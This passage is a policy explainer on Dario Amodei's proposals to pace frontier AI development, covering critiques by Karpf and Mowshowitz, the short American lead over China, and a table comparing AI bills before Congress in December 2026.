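Amodei's second essay partly answers Karpf by asking Congress to make the evaluators compulsory. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that complying with such a law should not protect companies from lawsuits. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas. A company that only wanted to protect itself would be unlikely to ask for these terms. Anthropic could still benefit from rules that resemble its existing practices, so Congress has good reason to seek advice from others too.

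Mowshowitz has a different objection. Amodei hopes to start a "race to the top", in which companies copy each other's good practices. He admits that this works better for the company in front, but staying in front also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz argues that competitors will then copy the pursuit of superintelligence along with the safety measures, which would do more harm than good if the measures are inadequate.

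### The length of the lead over China

Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay would therefore use up between an eighth and a quarter of the lead if China did not also slow down. Few people would call that reckless, but the extra year or two that Amodei wants could be longer than the entire lead.

His answer is to keep restricting China's access to chips while American companies slow down. Chinese developers would probably slow down to some extent anyway, because they would have fewer new American models to learn from. But a fixed limit is hard to sustain if only one side observes it. Once Chinese models reached that limit, Washington would have to choose between losing the lead and raising the limit. Limits shared by American companies could delay progress by months, but a delay of years probably needs China's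 agreement.

No such agreement was close in December 2026. Amodei welcomed the two governments' talks and incident channel, but neither included a commitment to limit AI capabilities. The American administration opposed slowing down, and China had objected to the chip restrictions that Amodei wants to keep. If Chinese officials see pacing as a way to preserve an American lead, they have little reason to take part. They might be more interested in a limit that both countries would reach at about the same time.

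### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed legally binding limits on frontier AI. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). None of these proposals had become law by early December.

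| Proposal | Main effect on the pace of AI | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | The government could block dangerous models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards | Revised, not law |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Companies would need approval before releasing an advanced model | Proposed, not law |
| SAFE AI Act | The government could limit how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |
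| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | A ban on superintelligence and its listed "precursor" traits, and a pause in advanced AI development | Introduced in September, not law |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to Amodei's proposal, because it would limit capability growth without banning any level of capability. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, which would meet Karpf's objection about who employs the evaluators. The MONITOR Act would do less to restrain recursive self-improvement, since a company could use a model for its own research without releasing it. Sanders and Casar's bill would halt AI progress. In November, Casar prioritised a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement, whose target is much closer to what Hendrycks and colleagues want to prevent.

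A new Congress meets in January 2027, and supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it passed, so even if Congress passed it that month, they would not start until July 2028, four months after the date by which OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher.
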